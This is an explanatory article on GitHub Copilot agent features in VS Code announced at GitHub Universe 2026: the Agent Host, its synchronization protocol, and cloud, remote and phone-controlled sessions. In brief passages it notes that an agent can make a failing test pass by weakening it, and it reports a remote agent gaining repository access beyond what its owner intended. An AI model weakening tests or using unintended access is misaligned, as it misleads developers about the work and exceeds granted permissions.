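# GitHub Copilot in VS Code at GitHub Universe 2026: the announced features and the year of changes behind them

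## What was announced, and where VS Code stood a year earlier

Visual Studio Code (VS Code) is Microsoft's free code editor for Windows, macOS and Linux. It is separate from Visual Studio, Microsoft's older and larger development environment. On the VS Code website, Microsoft describes the editor as lightweight and extensible. Programmers add languages and tools by installing extensions. GitHub Copilot is the AI coding assistant from GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service where developers store code and review each other's changes. In VS Code, Copilot completes code as the user types, answers questions in a chat panel and runs agents, which carry out whole tasks. Copilot is also available as a terminal program (Copilot CLI), as a standalone app, in GitHub Mobile and on github.com.

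GitHub Universe, GitHub's yearly developer conference, took place on October 28 and 29, 2026, at Fort Mason Center in San Francisco, as GitHub had announced on its blog. On the first day, GitHub published a changelog entry, *GitHub Copilot in VS Code, Universe releases* (2026), which describes twelve features. Microsoft published Hailey Victory's *VS Code Wrapped* (2026), a review of how the editor had changed since the previous Universe, that same day. Version 1.144 of VS Code also came out that day, according to the release list on Microsoft's VS Code Blog.

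The conference covered more than VS Code. In the keynote post, *GitHub Universe 2026* (2026), Jay Parikh, who heads Microsoft's CoreAI division, presented GitHub as "the most comprehensive, end-to-end software delivery system in the world". The main product launch was Copilot Fusion, which picks a model or a mix of models for each step of a task. Constantin's *GitHub Universe* (2026) also reported that GitHub Enterprise customers could now use every Copilot feature without a separate subscription, paying for what they use. The figure that made headlines came from GitHub's annual statistics, *Octoverse* (2026): more than 40% of pull requests, which are proposals to merge a set of changes into a project, began with an agent's first draft in September 2026. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) put the September count at 110 million and the March share at 17%.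 A GitHub representative told Turing Post that the March count was about 17 million, which is consistent with a sixfold rise. The figure doesn't measure how much of the agents' drafts survived review, and because it covers all of GitHub, it doesn't show how many VS Code users work with agents.

### One failing test, followed through the loop

Suppose a test of a function that reads dates fails, and the developer asks VS Code's chat to fix it. The language model only produces text, so the software around it has to open the files and run the commands. Julia Kasper calls that software the harness in the post *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (2026).

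The harness starts by assembling a prompt from standing instructions, the developer's request, a description of the project, any earlier conversation, and the tools that the model may call, each with a description and a required format. The model replies with a short structured text that names the terminal tool and the command `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests. The harness checks the arguments, starts the process, captures the output, and builds a second prompt that includes the error message. The second reply is a call to read the file with the date function. The third is an edit, which the harness writes to disk, and the fourth is a call to run the tests again, which pass. The fifth reply contains no tool call, so the loop can finish, and the developer sees the text of that reply as the answer.

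Kasper calls each pass a round and the whole exchange, from request to answer, a turn. A model that runs in such a loop is an agent. The user has some control while it runs, because certain tools wait for confirmation and the harness checks between rounds whether the user has cancelled. The harness also enforces a limit on tool calls and summarizes the earlier rounds when the history grows too long for the model.

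The loop ends when the agent makes no further tool call, which doesn't prove that the repair is good. An agent can also make a test pass by weakening it. The harness supports stop hooks, which inspect the agent's state before it finishes and can make it continue, but someone still has to read the change.

If the developer then asks for a second test to cover leap years, a new turn begins in the same session. A session is one continuing piece of work with an agent, including its conversation, plan, tool calls and file changes. A client is any program that shows or steers a session, such as VS Code or GitHub Mobile on a phone. Much of what GitHub announced in October 2026 concerns the link between sessions and clients, especially whether a session continues after its client closes.

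The harness affects the result almost as much as the model does. Kasper writes that Claude models edit files with one tool and GPT models with another, while Gemini models need reminders to call tools instead of describing the calls. Each model therefore gets its own instructions and tool set. The same model can behave differently in two products with different harnesses, so a new default harness, one of the October items, affects every task a user starts.

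### The twelve items and their release labels

Microsoft sorts unfinished Copilot features in VS Code into two stages. *February 2025 (version 1.98)* (2025) defined an experimental feature as one still in development and not yet ready for general use, and a preview feature as one still being refined. GitHub has its own scale, described in *Exploring early access releases with feature preview*. A feature in public preview has documentation but no service level agreement (a contractual promise about how well a service will run), and GitHub has no obligation to provide technical support for it. Once a feature is generally available, GitHub has fully tested it, considers it ready for production use and must support it.

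| Item in the changelog entry | What it does | Release label |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud sessions across clients | Runs an agent on GitHub's infrastructure; the user continues the session from VS Code, the Copilot app, GitHub Mobile, github.com or Copilot CLI | None |
| Agents on the user's own machines | Keeps sessions running after a VS Code window closes, on the same computer or a remote one | None |
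| Editor and Agents windows | Shows the same live session in both windows | None |
| Control from a phone | Steers an agent on the development machine through GitHub Mobile | None |
| Copilot harness | Becomes the default for new sessions | None |
| Copilot CLI installation | Comes with the VS Code setup | None |
| Model comparison | Runs several models or harnesses on one task and shows the results side by side | Preview |
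| Computer use | Lets an agent click and type in desktop applications | Experimental in the VS Code documentation; the user must switch it on |
| Building a client | Opens live sessions to other developers' programs through the Agent Host Protocol | None in the heading; the protocol has reached version 1.0 |
| Marketplace customizations | Helps users find ready-made additions for their agents | None in the heading |
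| Plugin and marketplace controls | Strengthens existing restrictions | None in the heading |
| Copilot connectors | Connects outside services | None in the heading |

A missing preview label is weaker evidence of general availability than an explicit declaration. The Agents window, for example, is a separate VS Code window for managing sessions. In July 2026 Microsoft still marked its improvements as a preview in the notes for *Visual Studio Code 1.130* (2026). In October GitHub described switching between that window and the editor without any label, but did not say that the window's status had changed.

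Copilot Fusion was prominent at the conference but has no item of its own among the twelve. Victory covers it, along with the harnesses of two competitors, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, which users can run inside VS Code. The release notes for 1.144 cover a wider range of features. A copy on Windows 11 Forum, *Visual Studio Code version 1.144 release available*, opens with a recap that includes experimental image generation, a new Markdown editor and a refreshed look for the whole program. The makers wrote all of these texts to get people to try the features.

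### The starting point in October 2025

Victory writes that at the previous Universe "working with agents in VS Code was still relatively new". The record from that autumn supports this, as most of what Microsoft and GitHub presented was not yet in the ordinary build of the editor, which Microsoft calls Stable. GitHub's entry for the occasion, *GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code gets upgraded* (2025), has four highlights. GitHub released all four to VS Code Insiders, a test build that the VS Code team uses every day and that installs alongside Stable.

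The first highlight was an integration of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which Copilot Pro+ subscribers could use without a separate account. The next was the Agent Sessions view, which listed the user's local and cloud sessions. Subagents let an agent pass a narrow job, such as researching how a program handles logins, to a second agent with its own context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The second agent returned only its result, so its search did not fill up the main conversation. Plan Mode made Copilot study the code and write a step-by-step plan before changing anything.

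Microsoft described the same features in the release notes for *September 2025 (version 1.105)* (2025). That version came out on October 9, before the conference, and Microsoft added the Universe material to the page afterwards. The highlights at the top of the page include planning, subagents and Codex as if they were part of 1.105, but each is available only in Insiders, according to notes further down.

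Users of the Stable version could already click a button in the chat to pass a task to GitHub's cloud coding agent, if the agent was switched on for the repository. VS Code forwarded the conversation, or a summary if it was too long, and the agent worked in the background and returned a pull request. This handed the task from one agent to another, but it did not let users carry a single live session from one program to the next, which the features announced in 2026 are meant to allow.

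The stable version of VS Code partly caught up on November 12, 2025, with *October 2025 (version 1.106)* (2025). Microsoft introduced that release under the name Agent HQ, meaning one place to start, follow and review Copilot and Codex sessions. The release turned on the Agent Sessions view by default and added a plan agent, which asked clarifying questions and waited for the user to approve its plan. Microsoft called the connection to Copilot CLI an "initial integration", and some features did not yet work in the version of the Sessions view that combined all providers in one list.

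Victory's mention of Universe 2025 links to the notes for VS Code 1.106. The year under review therefore starts from a version that reached Stable users only in November, and Stable users had fewer features than that during the conference. Agent sessions also used to stop as soon as the user closed the client, according to the VS Code team's recap for 1.144.

### From monthly to weekly releases

For ten years Microsoft released VS Code once a month, ending each cycle with an "endgame" week when engineers, product managers and designers tested one another's features. The last monthly release was version 1.110, on March 4, 2026. Version 1.111 followed a week later as the first weekly Stable release, according to Thurrott's *Visual Studio Code Moves to a Weekly Update Schedule* (2026). The team has kept that pace since, with fourteen versions in the fourteen weeks from version 1.130 on July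 22 to version 1.144 on October 28, and four more by November 25.

In *How VS Code Builds with AI* (2026), Pierce Boggan of the VS Code team credits agents with the change. A bug fix that once waited three weeks for the next release now reaches users in days. The team shortened the endgame week and automated part of that week's work. Copilot reviews every pull request before a colleague does. An agent launches the editor, opens the feature under test, takes screenshots and compares them with the expected behaviour. If a screenshot shows something broken, the agent tries to fix it. People still judge whether a change suits the product.

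Boggan supports the account with public figures from the VS Code repository. Developers made 5,104 commits, or saved sets of changes, between January 1 and March 10, 2026, up from 2,339 in the same period of 2025. The number of closed issues rose from 2,916 to 8,402. These figures measure only activity, so they can't be used to tell whether the editor got better or how many of the new commits repaired earlier ones. The team knew that new commits could introduce problems. Peng Lyu, an engineering manager, told Boggan that without good tests and checks, productivity is high for a week or two, and then "you quickly reach a ceiling where you keep regressing".

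GitHub adapted to the weekly releases by covering several versions in each changelog entry. The entry for the March 2026 releases covers versions 1.111 to 1.115, and the entry for May 2026 covers that month's releases. The "Universe releases" entry has the same form and nearly the same title, so it appears to be the next digest in the series, timed for the conference. Features in it may already have been available for weeks or months.

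Much of what GitHub announced at Universe 2026 was already in the Stable version of VS Code, whereas in 2025 GitHub had announced features before they reached Stable. The Agents window and remote agents reached Stable as previews in May. The Agent Host, the separate process that keeps sessions alive, was in version 1.130 in July. Copilot Fusion came to VS Code on September 30, according to the changelog entry that Victory links to, and model comparison was in version 1.143, a week before the conference. When GitHub writes of "the new Agent Host" in the October entry, it means new since the previous Universe.

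## The Agent Host: running agents outside the editor window

Until the summer of 2026, an agent session in VS Code usually belonged to the window in which the user started it. Each window has its own extension host, a process that runs extensions separately from the editor's core. *Introducing the Agent Host for persistent, portable agent sessions* (Lourens, Peet and Murtaugh, 2026) explains that the agent loop ran in this process, so closing the window stopped the agent. In the failing date test example, if the developer closed the window after the agent had edited the function but before it had rerun the test, the edit stayed on disk but the agent never reran the test.

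Conversations could be saved. VS Code can still open sessions from that period and still runs them in the extension host, according to VS Code's *Agent Host architecture*. But users couldn't continue such a session from another window or device. Every open window loaded its own copy of the agent software, and a busy extension could delay the agent because the two shared a process. In late 2025 the VS Code team let users close a chat and leave its agent working in the background, but only as long as the project stayed open.

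### Which process does what

The Agent Host is a separate process that runs harnesses and owns their sessions. On a developer's own computer, VS Code starts one in the background, and the Agents window and all editor windows connect to it. On a remote machine, the host runs as a standalone server.

When the developer asks for a fix to the date test, the window sends the request to the host, which passes it to an adapter. Each adapter connects one harness to the host. The Copilot harness runs in a child process managed by the Copilot SDK, while the Claude adapter loads Anthropic's SDK. The adapter translates events from the harness's loop into a common format, and the host adds them to the session state, the record of messages, tool calls, approvals and file changes that the windows display.

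Agents edit files and run terminal commands where the host runs. If the project uses a Dev Container, a sealed environment with the project's own tools, the host runs inside the container, and `npm test` uses the software installed there, not on the laptop. The language model can run elsewhere. Closing a window no longer stops a local session, but VS Code itself has to stay open because it manages the local host.

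The display, text box, approval buttons and extensions stay in the editor window. Extensions can provide tools to the agent, and VS Code can provide tools for its built-in browser. The host adds descriptions of these tools to the session, but when the model calls one, the host has to send the call back to the window that provided it. The drawback of this design is that a tool is unavailable if its window has disconnected, and extension tools work only in chats in an editor window where the extension is running.

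Suppose the developer has an extension that queries the project's database. After the window closes, the agent can keep editing code and running tests, but it can't query the database through the extension. In the June 2026 draft of the protocol, only one client at a time could supply tools to a session, according to Microsoft's *Session Channel*. Another client, such as a second open window, had to claim that role before its tools became available.

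### How clients connect and stay in step

In the old design, a window and its extension host could exchange private messages. A host that outlives individual windows may have to work with several versions of VS Code, so Lourens and colleagues needed a fixed message standard. Their standard, the Agent Host Protocol (AHP), uses JSON-RPC, a convention for sending method calls as JSON text. According to Microsoft's *Specification Overview*, a request carries an ID and must get exactly one response, while a notification has no ID and gets no response. Remote clients send these messages over a WebSocket, a two-way network connection, and local windows use a message port between processes.

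AHP keeps copies of the same data identical in several places. The method resembles Redux, a JavaScript library for managing the data behind a user interface, and Microsoft's *What is the Agent Host Protocol?* defines its parts:

- The **state** is a tree of data, such as the turns and tool calls of a session.
- An **action** is a typed description of one change. Only actions can change the state.
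- A **reducer** is a function that computes the next state: new state = reducer(old state, action).

The reducer has to be pure, meaning its result depends only on the state and the action. The host and its clients run the same reducer code so that they reach the same result when they start from the same state and apply the same actions in the same order. Early versions broke this rule in at least one place. The chat reducer read the local clock to work out when a chat had last changed, so two computers with different clocks could disagree. Version 1.0 of the protocol calculates the time from the action instead, according to the commit messages that Navigara's *Connor Peet* (2026) reproduces.

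A client connects with an `initialize` request. In the version that Microsoft's *Connection Lifecycle* describes, the request gives the client's ID and lists the protocol versions it can use, in order of preference. The request can also name channels for the client to follow. A channel is an address for one part of the state. For example, the root channel lists the available agents, and each session and terminal has its own channel. If the host supports none of the listed versions, it returns an error. Otherwise, it picks one and replies with a sequence number and a snapshot of each requested channel. The client then receives changes as numbered actions. Large items such as images stay outside the state, and the client fetches them separately.

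To change something, the client sends a `dispatchAction` notification. Microsoft's *Actions* lists the changes a client can make, which include starting or canceling a turn, approving or denying a tool call, renaming the session and changing the model. Only the host can add text to the agent's reply or mark a turn as complete, so a client can't forge the agent's answer. A client can report tool call results only for tools it provides.

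Each client applies its own actions immediately, because a remote session would feel slow if every change had to wait for the host. The client keeps these actions on a pending list until the host confirms them, and it displays the last confirmed state with the pending actions replayed on top. If another client's action arrives before the host confirms them, the client adds that action to the confirmed state and replays its pending actions again.

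### One message in two windows

Suppose the developer has one session open in an editor window and the Agents window, and both have received everything up to number 42. The action names below come from the June draft. According to Microsoft's *Changelog*, version 0.4 moved turns from the session channel to separate chat channels, so a client written today needs the newer definitions.

1. The developer types the request in the editor window. The window applies a `session/turnStarted` action to its own copy of the state, so the message appears immediately, and sends the action to the host.
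2. The host applies the action, gives it number 43 and starts the agent's work. It sends the numbered action to both windows.
3. The editor window finds its own ID on number 43, takes the action off its pending list and adds it to the confirmed state. Nothing changes on the screen. The Agents window finds another client's ID, applies the action and shows the message.
4. The model's reply arrives in pieces. The host sends each piece as a `session/delta` action, from number 44 onwards, and both windows add the text.
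5. The model asks to run `npm test`. The host sends a `session/toolCallReady` action, and both windows ask for approval.
6. The developer approves in the Agents window, which sends `session/toolCallConfirmed`. The host runs the command and passes the approval on, so the editor window stops asking.

If someone clicks "deny" in the editor window at almost the same moment as the approval, each window briefly shows its own answer. If the host processes the approval first, the tool call is no longer waiting for an answer when the denial arrives. The host returns the denial with a reason for rejecting it, and the editor window removes the denial from the pending list and shows the approved command. Microsoft's *Write-Ahead Reconciliation* calls this rule "server-wins". Such conflicts are rare because most actions only add something, such as a new turn or more text, and still make sense after another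 client's action.

The rule keeps the windows consistent, but it doesn't favour the more cautious answer. In this example, the command is already running when the denial fails, and the developer has to cancel the turn to stop it. The rule also covers only the session's state, not file contents. Version 0.2 of the protocol added a separate check for files. A client writing a file can specify the version it expects to replace, and the host refuses the write if the file has changed since that version.

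When a connection drops, the client reconnects and sends the last number it received. The host replays the missed actions, or sends a fresh snapshot if the gap is too long for its buffer. The client clears its pending list in either case, so the user has to resend any message that never reached the host.

A host crash is more serious. Microsoft advises treating any turn in progress as failed, even if the host restarts automatically. Since all local windows share one host, a crash can interrupt the agents in every window. In the old design, a crash of one window's extension host affected only that window's agents.

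### How far the Language Server Protocol is a precedent

Microsoft has separated an editor feature from the editor in this way before, with the Language Server Protocol (LSP). A language server is a program that provides services such as code completion and error checking for a programming language. LSP lets one language server work with many editors. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Language Server Protocol*, the protocol works at a common level of abstraction, so an editor doesn't have to understand the details of the language.

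AHP reduces the number of connections agents need in the same way. Connecting five clients directly to three harnesses takes fifteen separate connections, but a shared protocol takes only eight adapters, one for each client and harness. Both protocols use JSON-RPC and leave the server's inner workings to its developers. AHP standardizes only how a session appears to a client, not how an agent reasons or manages its context.

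LSP and AHP keep the important data in different places, which weakens the comparison. With LSP, the editor holds the text of the open documents and sends the server any changes. If a language server crashes, the editor can start another and send the documents again. With AHP, the host holds the authoritative copy of the session and the client has only a synchronized view, so AHP needs sequence numbers, replay and a rule for conflicts. LSP assumes one editor per server and can do without most of these features.

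The other difference is that an Agent Host can run commands and change files while no editor is connected. A language server mostly responds to queries, and when it proposes a change to the code, the editor applies it. In the June specification, an Agent Host's clients can approve tool calls, write and delete files, and type into terminals. A bug in an AHP client could approve a destructive command, which is more serious than the wrong suggestion a bug in an LSP client might show, so access to a host deserves the same care as a login to the machine.

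The Agent Client Protocol (ACP), which connects one client to one coding agent, is more like LSP than AHP is. Microsoft's *AHP and the Agent Client Protocol* describes AHP and ACP as complementary layers. A host could use AHP to coordinate its clients and ACP to talk to an agent. AHP and LSP also have different origins. AHP grew out of the needs of VS Code and its own windows, whereas OmniSharp, an early language server for C#, already worked with several editors when work on LSP began.

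### From remote sessions in May to version 1.0

The release notes show that the Agent Host was in the Stable version of VS Code before versions 1.129 and 1.133, both of which trade reports have credited with introducing it. In *Visual Studio Code 1.121* (2026), dated May 20, Microsoft described an "agent host" process and the new protocol, but only as experimental support for sessions on remote machines. On June 24, *Visual Studio Code 1.126* (2026) listed several chats in one "agent host Copilot session" among its highlights.

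The wider rollout began with version 1.129 on July 15. According to VS Code's *Visual Studio Code 1.129* (2026), the host was becoming available in both the editor window and the Agents window, and users could opt in through the setting `chat.agentHost.enabled`. The VS Code notes for version 1.130, a week later, gave the same instruction. By August 12, the opt-in instruction no longer appeared in VS Code's *Visual Studio Code 1.133* (2026), which covered the host but did not list it among the main features. Two weeks later, Lourens and colleagues wrote that the latest Stable version had the host enabled.

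The Agent Host first appeared in May, began rolling out more widely in July, and was on by default by late August, probably by version 1.133. Users still had to choose a harness that runs on the Agent Host, because the older Local harness stayed in the extension host.

Microsoft released version 0.2.0 of the protocol on May 28 and version 0.3.0 on June 5, and during this period it warned developers to expect breaking changes, which stop existing clients from working. A commit dated August 21, in Navigara's copy, adapts the editor to the "AHP 1.0.0 breaking changes", so the VS Code team had been working with version 1.0 for two months by the time of GitHub's Universe entry in October. Among other things, version 1.0 removed a command for copying a whole session and changed how the host reports that a terminal command has ended.

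Version 1.0 matters to anyone who writes a client because, from then on, the project's versioning rules require a new major version for any breaking change, which gives developers some warning. Before 1.0, Microsoft could make such changes in minor updates. New features can still arrive between major versions, and clients and hosts agree when they connect on which optional features they both support.

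### Building a client, and who has done so

Developers can try the protocol by running `code agent host`, which starts a standalone host. By default, the host accepts connections only from the same computer and requires a token. The `--tunnel` option allows connections from other computers through a dev tunnel, Microsoft's relay for connecting to a development machine. Developers can then write a client that follows a session, shows the changes, approves tool calls or contributes its own tools.

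Microsoft provides libraries for Rust, TypeScript, Kotlin, Go and Swift that contain the data types and handle the connection. The Swift library includes an example iPhone client. Microsoft has also published version 0.9.0 of a library for .NET, its platform for languages such as C#. Microsoft numbers the libraries separately from the specification, so the version number doesn't show which version of the protocol the library supports. A client needs to implement only the basic session and chat channels. For instance, one that only asks for approvals on a phone could leave out terminals.

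The specification and its repository are under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. The licence doesn't cover the agents used through the protocol. A host can require an access token before a client uses a particular agent, so a custom client for Copilot still needs a Copilot account.

There is little evidence that AHP is used outside Microsoft. In June, Microsoft's *Implementations* listed VS Code, the five libraries and AHPX, a command-line client that was the only entry that might have come from another developer. The only host listed was VS Code's own, although Microsoft had said in May that anyone could build a host for VS Code to connect to. On November 17, Peet and Lourens (2026) presented the protocol in *Building the Agent Host Protocol for sessions that continue across devices* as a way to reach sessions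 from editors, apps, phones and the cloud. GitHub and Microsoft make products in all of those categories, so AHP can be useful to them even if no other company adopts it. An independent host that works with VS Code would be a better test of whether the specification is complete, because its developers couldn't rely on the behaviour of Microsoft's code.

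## Continuing a session in the cloud, on another machine or from a phone

VS Code can run an agent on the user's own computer, on a remote machine that the user controls, or on GitHub's infrastructure. The location affects how long a session can continue after the program displaying it closes. The chat looks much the same in all three places, but the agent works with different files, tools and credentials, and a different machine has to stay on.

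On the user's own computer, the agent works in the project folder or in a worktree, a second working copy of the repository. It uses the tools installed on that computer, and its commands normally run with the user's logins. The computer has to stay awake with VS Code open.

A remote machine can be an office workstation or a rented virtual machine. Users usually connect to it over SSH (Secure Shell, an encrypted way to log in to another computer) or through a dev tunnel. According to VS Code's *Run and manage remote agent sessions*, the project, tools and session stay on that machine, and connecting copies nothing to the laptop. The remote machine must stay awake and online with its Agent Host running, but the laptop can be off. In *GitHub Copilot in VS Code at Universe 2026*, the Azure blogger Gregor Suttie (2026) thinks this suits people who already keep a virtual machine with the right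 network access. The agent can deploy a system and check it repeatedly from there while the user watches from a laptop.

Commands on the remote machine use the credentials available there, which can include more than the owner intended. *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials* (2026) describes an agent on a remote machine that gained access to extra GitHub repositories whenever its owner's editor connected over SSH. The owner had switched off SSH agent forwarding, which lets the remote machine use a laptop's keys, but VS Code's Git credential helper still supplied logins to Git. This happened in February 2026, before remote agents came to the Agents window, so it doesn't show whether that window's SSH connections have the same effect. Anyone who limits an agent by keeping credentials off its machine would need to test for it.

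GitHub provides a managed environment for each cloud session, with its own workspace and tools. According to VS Code's *Choose an agent harness*, turning on cloud sessions doesn't move local files or conversations there, so the agent can't see edits that exist only on the laptop. The name of the VS Code setting for cloud sessions, `chat.agentHost.cloudSandbox.enabled`, suggests that they run in GitHub's cloud sandboxes, which GitHub described in June 2026 as isolated Linux environments that use the existing Copilot login, with no API keys to manage. The agent therefore can't use a database password saved on the laptop unless someone adds it to the cloud environment.

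### What stops a session

The table covers sessions that use the Copilot harness. All the events happen to the user's own computer, here a laptop.

| Event | Agent on the laptop | Agent on a remote machine | Agent on GitHub's infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user closes the project folder | Keeps working while VS Code stays open | Keeps working | Keeps working |
| The user quits VS Code | Stops, because the local Agent Host stops too | Keeps working | Keeps working |
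| The laptop sleeps | Pauses, and the current turn may fail | Keeps working | Keeps working |
| The laptop loses its network connection | Can't reach a hosted model, though a command already running can finish | Keeps working; VS Code catches up when it reconnects | Keeps working; the user reconnects later |
| The laptop restarts | Stops; files already saved remain | Keeps working | Keeps working |

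Sleep and network loss have the effects shown in the laptop column because a sleeping computer runs no programs and the agent needs a reply from the model in every round of its loop. The official advice is to keep the host machine awake and online. An agent on a remote machine is affected in the same way if that machine sleeps, loses its connection or restarts.

An agent's ability to keep working also has limits. Extension tools still need their window to be open, and an agent that needs approval for a command waits until someone answers. If the developer from the earlier example closes the laptop just before a remote agent asks to run `npm test`, the agent may still be waiting for permission the next morning.

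Suttie lost a session to a forced restart the night before the Universe announcements. The files survived, but the conversation, the agent's plan and the checks it had completed were gone. Suttie concluded that the Agent Host would not have helped, because a restart also ends the host. That is right for the running agent, but the conversation may be recoverable. According to *Sync Copilot sessions to GitHub*, VS Code now copies Copilot sessions to the user's GitHub account by default. Users who want to keep the data on their own machine can set `chat.sessionSync.enabled` to false.

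VS Code's *Understand sessions and chats* distinguishes a saved conversation from its agent, which may have stopped, and its workspace, which may no longer exist. If a user can read a remote session but can't send a message, VS Code is probably showing a stored copy without a connection to the host.

Rebuilding a Dev Container also used to delete the Copilot chats inside it. *Visual Studio Code 1.147*, from November 2026, introduced an experimental option that keeps the chats on a Docker volume, storage that outlives the container. The option protects only containers created after the user turns it on, so the user has to rebuild an existing container once before it has any effect.

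### One cloud session from morning to lunch

GitHub opened its October announcement with an example of a single cloud session that a developer starts from a phone at the morning meeting, steers from VS Code at a desk and checks on github.com at lunch. With the failing date test as the task, the day could go like this:

1. At the meeting, the developer opens GitHub Mobile and asks for a fix. The agent starts in GitHub's managed environment, where it reads the code and runs the test. The developer can put the phone away.
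2. At the desk, the developer opens the Agents window, selects the session and asks for a leap-year test as well. The request joins the same conversation, so the agent still has its earlier findings and edits. The code stays in the cloud environment.
3. At lunch, the developer opens the session on github.com. According to GitHub, the page shows the agent's progress, token usage and session length, and the user can send another instruction or stop the agent.

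Users can also continue the session in the Copilot app or Copilot CLI. They can use the same five clients to continue sessions that began in a direct message in Slack or Microsoft Teams. In August GitHub introduced shared sessions in both services. A team starts one by mentioning @GitHub and then steers it together. The October entry mentions continuation only for sessions that began in direct messages. Suttie, who had not tried continuing one, was wary of how it would work in practice.

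Two earlier announcements led up to these features. On June 2, 2026, GitHub released cloud sandboxes for Copilot CLI in public preview and presented moving between devices as one of their uses. In August it announced that it would merge its cloud agent, the chat on github.com and the chat in GitHub Mobile into one experience with one policy for administrators.

The October entry has no release label for cloud sessions, but VS Code's documentation marks them as experimental. Users need to turn on the cloud sandbox setting and have an account with access to the service. With the setting on, new cloud sessions in the Agents window replace the older cloud agent, which ran on GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automated jobs.

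Unlike the old agent, the new sessions don't accept handoffs from local sessions. A developer who has been working with an agent on a laptop and has to leave must either keep the laptop awake and online or start a separate session in the cloud. The continuity GitHub advertises lets users switch devices while the agent keeps running where it started.

GitHub also decides how long the cloud environment lasts. In the June version of the sandboxes, stopping a session saved a snapshot of its files, environment variables and unfinished work, which GitHub restored when the user resumed. Deleting the session permanently removed the snapshot. GitHub charged $0.000024 per second of running time, plus $0.000003 per second for each gibibyte of memory, so an hour with four gibibytes cost about 13 cents, not counting the language model. Storing a snapshot cost half a cent per gibibyte per month. In companies,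 an administrator had to allow cloud sandboxes before anyone could use them.

### Working on a remote machine

To start a remote session over SSH, the user opens the Agents window, chooses SSH in the Environment picker and enters an address such as `user@hostname`. VS Code installs the program it needs on the other machine. The user then picks a project folder on that machine and writes the request. VS Code's guide suggests that, before any edits, the user ask the agent to report its operating system and current folder, and check that they belong to the intended machine.

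SSH works only if the laptop can reach the remote machine directly. A dev tunnel doesn't need this because it sends the connection through Microsoft's relay service. VS Code's *Developing with Remote Tunnels* describes this setup for ordinary editing, where the source code can stay on the remote machine. The user runs `code tunnel` on that machine, signs in with a GitHub or Microsoft account and leaves the command running. The session is then also available in a browser version of the Agents window, which can't connect over SSH.

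Opening a remote project in the editor doesn't reopen the agent's conversation. The user has to select the existing session from the list, because a new prompt starts a new session in the same folder. GitHub's claim that the editor and the Agents window stay in sync on one live session is true on the user's own computer, and supported tunnel connections can reopen a session in either window. Over SSH, however, switching windows currently opens only the folder, according to VS Code's guide to managing sessions. The same limit applies to Dev Containers and to WSL, the Linux system inside Windows.

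Until November, it was also awkward to view a running program in a remote session. If an agent started a web app on the remote machine, `localhost:3000` in the laptop's browser pointed to the laptop. The November 4 release, described in *Visual Studio Code 1.145*, added a preview feature that loads such pages through the remote host. The developer can open the app in the Agents window and, for example, tell the agent to move a misplaced button. The same release extended canvases, interactive visual surfaces that the user and the agent share, to remote sessions. Version 1.147 added previews of remote HTML files, so the user can view a page the agent wrote without starting a web server.

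Another experimental feature lets an agent itself start work on a second machine. For example, a developer on a Mac could ask the agent to run the tests on a connected Windows computer. The feature doesn't copy the project, so the folder must already exist on the Windows machine. The Agents window must stay open for messages to pass between the two sessions, and the remote agent sends the result back only if the developer asks it to.

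### Control from a phone

SSH and dev tunnels connect VS Code and its browser version to another machine. To reach a machine from GitHub Mobile, github.com, the Copilot app or Copilot CLI, the user registers it as a GitHub environment, which is a preview feature. Registration links an existing computer to the user's GitHub account so that other clients can find its sessions. GitHub doesn't supply a new machine or copy the code.

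GitHub's instructions for phone control begin on the development machine:

1. The user opens a terminal in the project folder and runs `code agent host --github-environment`. The flag, as its name indicates, makes the machine available as a GitHub environment.
2. The user leaves the machine and the host running.
3. In GitHub Mobile, the user opens one of the machine's sessions or starts a new task.
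4. The phone sends the user's instructions. The agent reads files, makes edits and runs commands on the development machine, and the phone shows its progress.

If the instruction is to fix the date test, the agent runs `npm test` on the development machine with the tools installed there, so the phone doesn't need the code or the test program. The phone can go offline without stopping the agent, but it can't wake the development machine if that machine goes to sleep.

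On October 29 Suttie could not find the `--github-environment` flag in VS Code's release notes or Agent Host documentation, and so treated the command as GitHub's wording and did not vouch for it. In late November, the two most relevant VS Code pages still did not document the flag. The November 21 version of the Agent Host page covers only `code agent host` and the `--tunnel` option. The November 25 remote sessions guide instead documents a menu that achieves the same result. To register a machine, the user selects the antenna icon in the Agents window or the chat, chooses GitHub Environments and signs in.

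Since version 1.147, users connected to an SSH host, a WSL system or a dev tunnel can share it as a GitHub environment from their laptop. Previously, they had to register the remote machine from that machine itself. When they disconnect, VS Code prompts them to choose whether to keep sharing. If they do, the remote host keeps running and its existing sessions remain available from a phone. A developer could start the repair on an office workstation over SSH, disconnect the laptop and follow the same session on the way home.

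Phone control existed before October. *Remote control for Copilot CLI sessions now generally available* (2026) announced a separate version on May 18. The user types `/remote on` in a Copilot CLI session, which then appears in GitHub Mobile and on github.com. From the phone, the user can redirect the agent and approve or deny its requests. According to GitHub's instructions, the terminal can also show a QR code that opens the session on the phone, and `/keep-alive busy` keeps the computer awake while the agent is working.

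The older route opens one terminal session at a time. A GitHub environment gives access to the machine's supported sessions and lets the user start new tasks, which is the main addition in October. The older route is generally available, while GitHub environments are still in preview. Their available actions also differ by client, so a button that works in VS Code may be missing on the phone.

### What a shared machine exposes

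A client connected to a shared machine can use the host's supported sessions, its tools and the files in its workspaces, not just the conversation on the screen. The client can also start new sessions, so someone who gains access can ask an agent to read other projects or run commands.

The login method depends on the type of connection. SSH uses the remote machine's own authentication. Dev tunnels require a GitHub or Microsoft account by default, but the owner can allow anonymous access. In that case, anyone who discovers the tunnel's address can start agent sessions on the machine, and if the agent approves its own commands, those commands run with the owner's credentials. A GitHub environment requires the GitHub account that registered the machine. Anyone who takes over that account may be able to run an agent on the machine, so the account's password and second factor protect the machine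 as well as the code on GitHub.

GitHub environments also send data to GitHub, which stores a copy of the session's actions for its list of sessions and their history. Conversations aren't end-to-end encrypted, so GitHub could read them. A company that keeps its source code on its own servers would have to consider this even though the agent works only on the company's machines, because a conversation can include code and command output.

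Users can stop sharing by selecting Off in the menu with the antenna icon, but neither this nor disconnecting a client stops an agent that is already working. If an agent on a remote machine is doing something harmful, the user has to stop the task in its session before ending the sharing. A machine removed from the list of GitHub environments may reappear, because the application that registered it can register it again.

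## The Copilot harness and the retirement of the Local harness

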